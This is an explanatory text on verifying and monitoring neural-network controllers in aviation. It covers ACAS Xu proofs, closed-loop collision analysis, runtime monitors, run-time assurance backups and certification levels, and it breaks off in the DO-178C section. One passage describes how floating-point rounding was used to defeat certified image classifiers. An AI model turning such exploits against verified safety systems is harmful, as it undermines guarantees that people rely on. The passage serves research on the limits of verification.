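Researchers and regulators continue to look for problems once the systems are in service, by collecting the reports that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast whenever they instruct a pilot to manoeuvre. If a system fails to issue a needed instruction, it sends no report.

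## What mathematical proof can and cannot show about a flight network

However many flights a simulator runs, it tests one set of inputs at a time, and a failure can lie between two tests. A mathematical proof covers a whole region of inputs at once. For a neural network f, it establishes a statement of the form

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) is in set Y

Network verification tries to prove that every input in a set X produces an output in a set Y. Engineers choose both sets. For example, X might contain every encounter in which another aircraft is close and straight ahead, and Y every output except "carry on". A verification tool either proves the statement, finds an input in X whose output is outside Y (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

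The networks in this section are research prototypes and test cases. None of them is a certified product.

### A proof small enough to check by hand

Many verification tools are designed for networks of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Take a network with two of them, whose input x is an aircraft's offset from the centreline, anywhere from −10 to 10 metres:

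first unit = max(0, x)

second unit = max(0, −x)

output = first unit + second unit

Suppose the network's output must never exceed 12. Testing every whole-number input from −10 to 10 gives no output above 10, but it doesn't check the inputs in between.

A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each unit gives between 0 and 10, so the output is between 0 and 20. This range is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it allows both units to give 10 at once, which no x can produce.

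Splitting the problem into cases works better. If x is zero or more, the second unit gives 0 and the output is x, which is at most 10. If x is negative, the first unit gives 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 10. These cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 12.

Each extra unit can double the number of cases to check, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical tools use quick bounds to settle as many units as possible and split only the rest into cases.

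Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to put off most of the splitting. Their tool searches for a counterexample, and during the search it lets the numbers in the network temporarily disagree with one another. Suppose it has to find out whether the output of the small network can reach 5:

1. It starts with every value at 0, then sets the output to 5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so it sets the first unit's output to 5.
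3. That unit needs an input of 5 to produce 5, so it sets x to 5.
4. The second unit's input is now −5, so its output is 0, and all the numbers agree.

The tool has found x = 5 without splitting any units. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. In tests on the aircraft networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

### Replacing a two-gigabyte table

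Those aircraft networks came from work on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises turns rather than climbs and descents. Its lookup table is more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate the table.

They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes in the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds. It gives a score to each of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong one at 3 degrees per second. The lowest score wins. Each network has about 13,300 weights, so at four bytes per weight they need

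45 × 13,300 × 4 bytes ≈ 2.4 megabytes

The networks are an early prototype, and faults in them are not faults in the certified system.

Engineers can in principle check every entry in a table, but a network also gives answers for all the situations between the entries. Katz and colleagues therefore tested ten properties with Reluplex, some of them on most of the networks and others on only one:

| Property | Networks proved | Refuted | Timed out | Total time |
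|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder close, straight ahead and approaching: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 hours |
| 4. Intruder close, straight ahead, slower and flying away: no "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 hours |
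| 5, 6, 9 and 10. The expected advisory in one particular region each | 4 | 0 | 0 | 89 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 hours |

The answers took about ten days of computing in all. A refuted property does not always indicate a fault in the network. The researchers later decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The failure of property 8 was a real error, because the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. The advisory it gave looked normal, which makes this a subtle failure. Simulations had already shown signs of the mismatch, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

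A proved property can also be worth less than its description suggests. Property 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. They therefore meet within

1,800 / (980 + 960) ≈ 0.93 seconds

In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about

½ × speed × turn rate × time² ≈ ½ × 980 × 0.052 × 0.93² ≈ 22 feet

Two aircraft at the same height must stay 500 feet apart horizontally to avoid a near mid-air collision, so in that case the proof rules out a bad advisory when even a good one would hardly help.

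Katz and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. At three of five test points, it stayed the same for the largest change they tried. Such a proof limits the harm from a slightly inaccurate sensor but does not protect against a large but plausible error, because the network may give the right advisory for the false reading.

### Proved properties and collisions in the same system

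All ten properties concern a single advisory, but a collision results from a series of advisories, each of which changes the network's input a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this closed loop in the same 45 networks.

They made the problem as easy as they could for the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. Then they worked backwards from the collisions:

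1. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million groups, by position, heading, speeds, previous advisory and whether the aircraft were losing vertical separation.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept the ones where the advisory would have led to the collision.
4. They repeated this until no situations remained, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active.

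If no group can be traced back that far, the system is safe under these assumptions. To keep the number of situations finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. Whenever they found a collision, they replayed it without the rounding.

The method usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but the two still collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding an advisory that forbids turning. But even at the intruder's top speed of 1,200 feet per second, the aircraft would have had more than 45 seconds to respond, enough for the slowest one to fly more than 4,000 feet. A better series of turns could probably have avoided the collision.

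A second case is more worrying. The intruder was coming from behind. The aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network commanded a turn back into it, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

In a third case, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder was directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to it jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. This changed one of the network's inputs as much as possible, although the real situation had barely changed. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

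The properties proved with Reluplex are still true of the networks, but they don't guarantee that the aircraft will not collide.

Bak and Tran proved safety for a narrower case, where the system's own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million groups. It applies to the version with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to use that version to benefit. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. Just below the proved range, at 964 feet per second, Bak and Tran found a case in which the original networks lead to a collision.

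Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million random encounters contained about 17 collisions on average. When a collision also required the aircraft to lose vertical separation at the right moment, there was about one in 21 million encounters, and none in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second.

### How rounding can break a proof

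Many verification tools treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds after nearly every step. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

The exact sum is 100.8, so a proof that it exceeds 100.5 is correct. But if the computer adds the numbers in the first order, the result it gets does not exceed 100.5.

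*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this can happen in real networks. Jia and Rinard used small image classifiers trained on handwritten digits and tiny photographs, not aircraft networks. MIPVerify, a verification tool, had certified that no slight change to certain images could alter their classification. Jia and Rinard dimmed each image until the tool could only just certify it, then searched for a slight change that would alter the classification.

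Researchers tried 64 images on five programs that run the same network, and broke the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. The program that used a fast method of calculating the network's layers failed on 32 of the 64 images, while the most resistant program failed on 8. A proof about a set of weights that holds on one computer may therefore fail on another. Differences of the same kind made Lockheed Martin's simulated F-16 drift off its path when its policy moved to a new graphics processor.

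Jia and Rinard deliberately searched for the worst images, and a sensor reading would rarely land so close to a boundary by accident. They warn that proving a property with a little room to spare guarantees nothing unless someone has also bounded the rounding error. A tool can bound that error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, but the bounds then apply only to a particular way of running the network. Reluplex did not have this protection. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected the error if it grew too large, which Katz and colleagues acknowledge is not a guarantee.

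Bak and Tran's method largely avoids the problem, because it runs the network on a finite list of rounded inputs instead of reasoning about its arithmetic. The aircraft then has to run the network the same way the test did.

### When the input is a picture of a runway

For ACAS Xu, the region X is five ranges of numbers. A camera network takes in an image, and no formula separates pictures of a runway from other grids of pixels. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that there is no established mathematical model of the images a system might encounter. Checking every possible image is infeasible, because even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 brightness values, and splitting each value's range in two gives 2¹²⁸ regions, nearly all of them filled with noise.

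Researchers often start from one real image and let every pixel change slightly. The resulting set of images is easy to define, but it leaves out most of what goes wrong on a runway, such as a shadow that changes many pixels by a large amount.

Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a small network with the same task as TaxiNet, keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centreline. (A different Katz, Guy, led the work on Reluplex.) They replaced the camera with a second network, a generator, that turns an offset and a heading into a picture of the runway. Two further inputs vary details such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Connecting the generator to the taxiing network gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128.

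They divided the possible offsets and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verification tool calculated the smallest and largest steering command that any generated picture could cause. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach next. Suppose the aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second, its offset is between 2.00 and 2.17 metres, and it points 4.5 to 5 degrees towards the centreline. One second later, its offset is between

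2.00 − 5 × sin(5°) ≈ 1.56 metres and 2.17 − 5 × sin(4.5°) ≈ 1.78 metres

The calculation treats every cell that overlaps this range as fully reachable. This makes the result cautious, because it includes some positions the aircraft could never reach. If this whole enlarged set stays on the runway, the aircraft does too.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting offset if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of the runway's direction, it reaches a narrow band near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The method gave no guarantee when the aircraft started near the edge with its nose pointing outwards.

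The proof covers only images that the generator can make. The generator learned from 10,000 simulated images of one 200-metre stretch of runway at Grant County airport, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. So the proof can hold even though a painted stripe led a simulated Caravan off the runway at the same airport.

The researchers checked how closely the generator could reproduce each of its training images. The check showed that an alternative generator drew only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof based on that generator could have been mathematically sound but applied to a runway with no visible dashes. Comparing generated images with the training images cannot reveal a shadow or stripe that was missing from the training images. The researchers also left out the extreme values of the two extra inputs because those values often produced pictures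 with visible flaws.

Later work tightened the bounds. Enlarging the reachable set to whole cells at every step makes the overestimate grow, so the set can extend beyond the runway even when the aircraft would stay on it. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the overestimate by analysing two steps together. In one taxiing test with larger cells, the single-step methods failed to prove safety at 3 seconds but the two-step method succeeded, though it does not make the generator any more realistic.

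### What the tools could handle by 2026

An annual competition tracks progress in tools for verifying neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 tools and 30 sets.

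The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. The competition uses 186 combinations of property and network, slightly more than in 2017, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved them all, proving 139 and refuting 47. Other sets were harder:

| Problem set | Weights per network | Inputs that vary | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
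| Generated road images, with a network that estimates distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The road-image networks have up to 68 million weights, but only five numbers vary, so the tools solved nearly all of the problems. The photograph networks are much smaller than the largest of these, but their inputs vary in thousands of ways. The competing team that proposed the photograph set had removed the photographs that a simple method could already verify, so the tools would do better than 80 percent on ordinary ones. The largest network in the competition had 138 million weights, and some of its problems changed only one pixel.

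For images, the proofs cover only small changes. One of the competition's networks, trained to make such proofs possible, classified 84 percent of its test photographs correctly. A tool could prove for only 66 percent of the photographs that the answer stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For a similar network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, or about 3 percent of the brightness range, the share was 35 percent. A shadow on a sunny runway can easily darken the pixels by more than 8 steps.

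The tools also make mistakes. On the main set of problems, the organisers counted one of the winner's answers as incorrect, and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Some of these errors were missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Vibecheck came second with no incorrect answers, although its developers had Anthropic's Claude Code write it in two months. The organisers tightened their rules on rounding in 2026, so a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance no longer overturns another tool's proof. They eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

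Most of the problems still concern a single answer from a network, but one concerns whether a learned controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. In that problem, a small network approximates the quadrotor's motion, much as the generator replaced the camera, so the tools only have to handle ReLU units. A proof then applies to the approximation, and engineers have to measure separately how far the approximation differs from the real aircraft.

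## Monitors and backup controllers in flight

Engineers run simulations and write proofs before a flight, using assumptions about the aircraft's sensors and the images and weather it will encounter. A monitor runs during the flight, when those assumptions may prove wrong. Some monitors check whether the aircraft should use a learned component's latest output. Others track the aircraft's motion and switch control to a simpler, trusted controller when it gets close to a limit. Engineers call this combination of monitor and backup run-time assurance.

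The monitors for learned vision described here are research prototypes. Real aircraft have long used run-time assurance, but mostly to protect human pilots rather than learned controllers.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

A detector for out-of-distribution inputs compares each new image with the training images. It usually compares features extracted by a neural network, because raw pixels change too much with small movements of the camera. If the new image's features are too far from those of the training images, the detector raises an alarm. Engineers might set the threshold at a distance that 99 percent of ordinary images stay below, in which case about 1 percent of ordinary images will cause false alarms.

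The detector measures how unusual an image is, not whether the network's output is wrong. A wet runway may look unfamiliar and still cause no error. An image that looks familiar but causes an error is more dangerous. The stripe at Grant County caused TaxiNet to make errors in ordinary morning light, and it covered only a small part of the picture, so a detector might well have passed the image. A detector that uses the same network's features can also miss the same details.

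### A network that estimates its own error

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway and predict how wrong each answer might be. For each corner, it gives a horizontal and a vertical position in the image, each with a standard deviation, σ. If the errors follow a bell curve and σ is 1 pixel, about 95 percent of them are smaller than 2 pixels.

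The training images are labelled with the correct corners, but not with the correct σ. The network learns σ from the formula that training minimises. For one coordinate, it is essentially

training error = ½ × (error / σ)² + log σ

Suppose the network is wrong by 3 pixels. The formula gives 4.5 for a σ of 1, about 2.3 for a σ of 10, and about 1.6, the lowest possible value for this error, for a σ of 3. Overconfidence and excessive caution both raise the value, so σ moves towards the typical size of the error for that kind of image.

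Predictions like these are calibrated if the stated probabilities match what happens, so that 90 percent of the true positions fall within the 90 percent ranges. The ranges also have to be narrow to be useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Valentin and colleagues used about 10,000 images from the LARD dataset for training and 1,261 for testing. Their networks located the corners to within 0.5 to 0.8 pixels on average, and the version they examined most closely had a typical σ of about 1 pixel. That version was slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing every σ by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. All versions processed 30 to 60 images a second on an ordinary laptop.

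The test was easier than a real landing because the test images came from the same dataset as the training images, and the researchers had cropped each one to make sure it contained the runway. A more basic problem is that σ is itself an output of the trained network. Valentin and colleagues warn that the network can be badly wrong on an unfamiliar image and still give a small σ.

### Margins from past errors

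Conformal prediction puts a margin around a network's output without using its σ or assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. Engineers run the network on images with known answers that it did not train on, and sort the errors by size. With 999 images and a target of 99 percent, the margin is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.4 metres, the software treats each later estimate as correct to within 1.4 metres. On average, this holds at least 99 percent of the time, provided the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the 999.

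That condition is the method's weak point because it does not hold on an unfamiliar runway. The 99 percent figure is also an average over all circumstances, so all the misses could occur on one sunny afternoon. Rare errors require a lot of data, since a margin that fails only once in 10 million images needs about 10 million images with known answers.

### Checking the corners against a real runway

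Satellite-navigation receivers have a way of catching a bad signal without knowing the true position. With more than the minimum of four satellites, a receiver can check whether one position fits all the signals, and if none does, at least one signal is wrong. The technique is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, and Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners:

1. The software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the network's four corners, giving more weight to coordinates with a small σ.
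2. From the known dimensions of the runway, it calculates where the corners should appear from that position.
3. It divides each gap between the calculated and reported coordinates by its σ, then squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting in step 1.
4. If the total exceeds a threshold, it rejects the whole set of corners.

Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude are six unknowns, which leaves two coordinates' worth of information for the check. In that case, the chance that a healthy reading exceeds a threshold T is

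e^(−T/2)

so a threshold of 9.2 gives 1 percent false alarms. The calculation depends on good calibration. If the real errors are 20 percent larger than σ suggests, the false-alarm rate rises to about 4 percent. If σ is too large, the gaps look less significant and the check misses more faults.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. A runway of the known length would not look like that from any possible aircraft position, so the total was far above the threshold. When the researchers introduced the same error into the other test images, the totals were clearly separate from those of normal readings.

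The check fails when all the corners are wrong in the same way. Suppose the camera has slipped in its mount and every corner appears 10 pixels too far left. A slight turn of the aircraft would produce almost the same picture, so the software finds a position and attitude that fit, and accepts them. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets weaker as the errors become more correlated and detects nothing if they are perfectly correlated. The software could instead take the attitude from gyroscopes, which would leave only three unknowns and five coordinates' worth of information to expose the error. But an error in the gyroscopes' heading would then make good images fit worse too.

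A learned component can also monitor the rest of the aircraft. Engineers at Caltech developed a controller that infers a rotor failure from the aircraft's motion, without a sensor on each rotor, and compensates in less than a second. According to one of their pilots, the correction "makes it feel as though nothing has changed". This helps keep the aircraft in the air, but autopilots mask growing problems in the same way, so the controller should report the failure as well as correct for it.

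### One real alarm in a hundred

Suppose a landing network makes a dangerous misreading on one approach in 10,000. A monitor catches 99 percent of these and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the other approaches. In a million approaches:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misreading | 99 | 1 |
| Correct reading | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about one in a hundred, are real. The aircraft also abandons about one approach in a hundred unnecessarily, which would mean five such go-arounds a day at an airport with 500 of these landings.

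One misreading per million approaches still gets past the monitor. To meet a target of one in 10 million, the monitor can miss at most one misreading in 1,000. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more misreadings but also cause more false alarms.

Proving such a low miss rate is hard too. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 misreadings, all of them caught, to show that the monitor misses no more than one in 1,000. At one misreading in 10,000 approaches, collecting that many would take 30 million approaches, so engineers have to introduce the faults artificially. If the corner check caught the 184-metre error in all 1,261 test images, that would show only that it misses no more than about one in 420 errors of that kind. The wide separation between good and bad totals is better evidence than the count, but it is not evidence about other kinds of error.

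The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as one decision. A one-minute approach at 30 images a second involves 1,800 images, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per image would produce 18 false alarms. Engineers can require the alarm to last for ten images in a row, which removes isolated false alarms but delays the response by a third of a second. This removes fewer of the false alarms caused by something that stays in view, such as an odd shadow.

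False alarms can cancel a monitor's benefit if people can ignore it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had six warning systems meant to keep pilots from flying into the ground, but that the accident rate per flight hour did not change. The warnings often came too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off. They also could not help a pilot who had lost consciousness.

### A simple controller behind a complicated one

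Run-time assurance takes the response out of the pilot's hands. The main published standard for it is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, from an international standards body. It applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation development process, such as a neural network or a bought-in program whose source code is unavailable. Four trusted parts surround that function:

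- An input manager checks the sensor data before the other trusted parts use them.
- A safety monitor decides whether the aircraft is getting too close to a limit.
- A recovery function, the backup controller, keeps the aircraft safe.
- A switch passes on the commands of either the complex function or the backup.

The monitor switches to the backup controller at an inner boundary, before the system reaches the outer boundary that marks failure, because detection, switching and recovery all take time. The distance between the two boundaries is the recovery margin. The backup starts too late if the margin is too small and keeps interrupting safe flying if it is too large. The standard requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor to the end of the recovery, and advises them to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

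An aircraft is protected only where the monitor can detect a problem and the backup can handle it. If the monitor works from 200 to 10,000 feet and the backup needs at least 800 feet to recover, the aircraft is protected between 800 and 10,000 feet. The standard requires operators to stay within the protected range. This seriously restricts a network that lands aircraft, because the backup also has to work close to the ground.

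In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts (the monitor, the switch and the backup) must meet the level of assurance that the complex function's job would normally demand. If an error in the learned controller could be catastrophic, all three need the strictest development process. This takes less work than assuring the learned controller itself because the trusted parts are simpler. The backup may fly less efficiently than the network, as long as it is safe everywhere the network operates.

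Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the aim of this design, which is to keep any unexpected behavior that remains in the learned component from affecting safety. How well this works depends on whether the limits cover every dangerous behavior of this kind.

### Pulling up at the last moment

The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it. Auto GCAS is conventional software, and the pilot fills the role that the standard calls the untrusted complex function.

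The timing comes from the recovery margin. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 700 feet per second, and rolling level takes 1.5 seconds. In that time it descends

700 × sin(30°) × 1.5 = 525 feet

Gravity uses up about 1 g of the 5 g pull, so the aircraft then follows a curve with a radius of

700² / (4 × 32.2) ≈ 3,800 feet

and loses another

3,800 × (1 − cos(30°)) ≈ 510 feet

before it is level. The recovery has to begin at least 1,035 feet above the ground. If the estimated height is 300 feet too high, the system starts 300 feet too late and the aircraft crashes during the recovery. Engineers can add 300 feet to the margin, but then the system will interrupt some dives that the pilot was about to end safely.

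The developers ranked avoiding harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. Putting collision prevention last makes sense given that pilots had disliked six earlier warning systems. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of nuisance alarms and on recoveries that resembled a pilot's.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about one in 560 for the situations tested. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum in December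 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that it also saved an F-22 pilot in June 2020.

This is strong evidence that a simple backup can save lives, since undamaged aircraft flying into the ground account for three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. The evidence for how often it works is weaker. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 percent of these deaths. But even 12 successes in a row would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 percent, and a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent.

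The record also doesn't transfer directly to learned controllers. Pilots rarely need the system, but a neural network might fly close to the limit far more often, and the backup could fail each time.

### The X-62A's 200 limits

Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A with run-time protection. The aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022.

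Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that a trip can be disconcerting because "things still look like they're going bad initially". He credits the trips with keeping the risk of every AI flight no greater than that of normal F-16 flying. The engineers could therefore try a controller before showing it was reliable. This means a flight without an accident is evidence that the whole arrangement, including the trips and the pilot, is safe, but much weaker evidence that the controller is reliable.

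Adding limits increases the number of needless trips. If each of 200 limits caused a needless trip once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, there would be a needless trip every 50 hours on average. On a test flight, a needless trip wastes a few minutes. An uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot to take over, so its backup has to be able to continue the flight or land.

### When the backup has the same false altitude

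The X-62A's AI had to stay above 10,000 feet in its dogfights. If the AI and its monitor share an altimeter that reads 300 feet high, the aircraft can descend to 9,700 feet without the monitor starting the backup controller. If the altimeter is wrong on one flight in 10,000, making the backup more reliable doesn't help on those flights.

A false sensor can also start a backup that nobody needs, as happened with the stall protection on Qantas 72.

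ASTM addresses this with an input manager, which must check all the data for consistency with known behaviour, for example by comparing independent measurements. The backup may use only data that have passed. The input manager must also report how accurate and how old each value is, so the monitor could widen its margin when the data are poor. These requirements would have ruled out the original MCAS, which used unchecked data from a single vane.

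Monitors and backup controllers don't remove the problem of faulty sensor data, because the input manager has to rely on the same kinds of checks that a frozen vane or a slowly drifting sensor can pass. Adding a sensor that works on a different principle, such as a radio altimeter, helps more.

### A steady course to the wrong place

Limits on bank, speed and g-force are meant to catch an aircraft that is about to lose control. An aircraft lined up with a taxiway instead of a runway breaks none of these limits, and neither does one taxiing straight but two metres off the centreline. For subtle failures, this is a bigger gap than a shared sensor, because the monitor can miss the failure even with perfect data.

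Nagarajan and colleagues point out that the limits can also cover the operation as a whole, including its altitude, speed, duration and area. A monitor could require a landing aircraft to stay within a narrow corridor to the runway. If the taxiway is 150 metres from the runway, a satellite position accurate to a few metres is enough to show that the aircraft is in the wrong place.

The same position is not accurate enough to enforce TaxiNet's limit of 1.5 metres. Enforcing it would require a second source at least as accurate as the camera, and an aircraft with one might not need the network. Run-time assurance is therefore much better at catching large errors in a learned component than small ones. Small errors may be acceptable if the operation leaves room for them, for instance on a wider runway.

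A corridor also has to match the intended destination. If the mission software has chosen the wrong airport, the aircraft can stay inside an otherwise valid corridor all the way there.

### Controllers that lean on the backup

If a learned controller needs its backup on one flight in 1,000, and the backup independently fails one time in 1,000, both fail on one flight in a million. If the controller needs the backup on every flight, the failure rate rises to one in 1,000, however safe the two looked together in tests.

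Reinforcement learning can produce such a controller. If the backup is active during training and prevents every crash, the controller may never learn which of its commands were dangerous. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 880 controllers trained to balance a pendulum or dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the backup enforced a speed limit that became stricter as the spacecraft got closer.

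After training, the researchers tested the controllers with the backup on and off. The table shows the share of successful runs for one training method and one type of backup:

| Task | Penalty for using the backup in training | Success with backup on | Success with backup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
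| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

In two-dimensional docking without a penalty, most of the success depended on the backup. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that controllers "sometimes" become dependent on it. Results varied between training runs, so one controller that works without the backup doesn't show that the training method reliably prevents dependence.

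One remedy is to reduce the reward whenever the backup steps in. This worked in three dimensions but only partly in two, where success still fell from 73 to 46 percent. Across all the experiments, the most effective approach was to train without a backup and penalise violations of the limits directly. That is practical in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. For training on real hardware, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising use of the backup. They also found less dependence on a backup that stepped in only at the edge of a predefined safe region.

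These tasks are much simpler than flying, so the percentages don't apply to aircraft. Engineers can still test an aircraft's controller with the backup off, at least in simulation, and doing so takes few resources. Once the aircraft is in service, they can also use the logs to count how often the backup activates, which will reveal a controller that needs it on every flight even if nothing goes wrong.

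Training with a backup can also help. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports that without the backup and its penalty, learned controllers did worse at balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a simulated quadrotor. For the quadrotor, a measure of deviation from the target state tripled, from 2.33 to 6.99. The comparison removed the backup from both training and testing, so the backup may have improved what the controllers learned, or they may simply have depended on it during the test. Turning the backup off only for the final test, as Hamilton and colleagues did, would show which.

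## How regulators decide whether such a system may fly

Before a civil aircraft enters service, its maker has to convince a regulator that the software on board is safe enough. EASA and the FAA settled long ago what counts as evidence for conventional software, but they are still deciding what should count for learned components. As far as the public record shows, neither had approved a learned component for a safety-critical function on board a civil aircraft by early December 2026.

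### From the severity of a failure to the evidence required

For conventional software, the usual route has three steps:

1. Engineers work out how each function could fail and give every failure condition a severity class.
2. The worst condition that a software error could cause normally sets the software's design assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety.
3. The level determines how much evidence the maker has to produce under DO-178C, a standard for airborne software that both regulators accept.

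Because the classes describe effects, one kind of mistake can fall into several of them. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, assessed an experimental network that identifies devices plugged into an aircraft computer by their electrical behaviour. They tried it on cabin and emergency lights. They rated getting a light's colour wrong as having no effect on safety, judging a working light to be broken as minor, and judging a broken light to be working as major. If the network mistakes another device for a light and the computer powers it, it could cause a fire, which they rated catastrophic.

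| Level | Worst effect | Objectives in DO-178C | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |

An assurance level describes how rigorously software was developed and checked, not how often it will fail. Testing cannot confirm that software meets the strictest failure-rate targets before it enters service, so regulators accept a rigorous development process instead, on the assumption that more checking leaves fewer errors.

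### Why one picture can pass the coverage test

DO-178C requires makers to trace every requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code back to a requirement. They write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests run.

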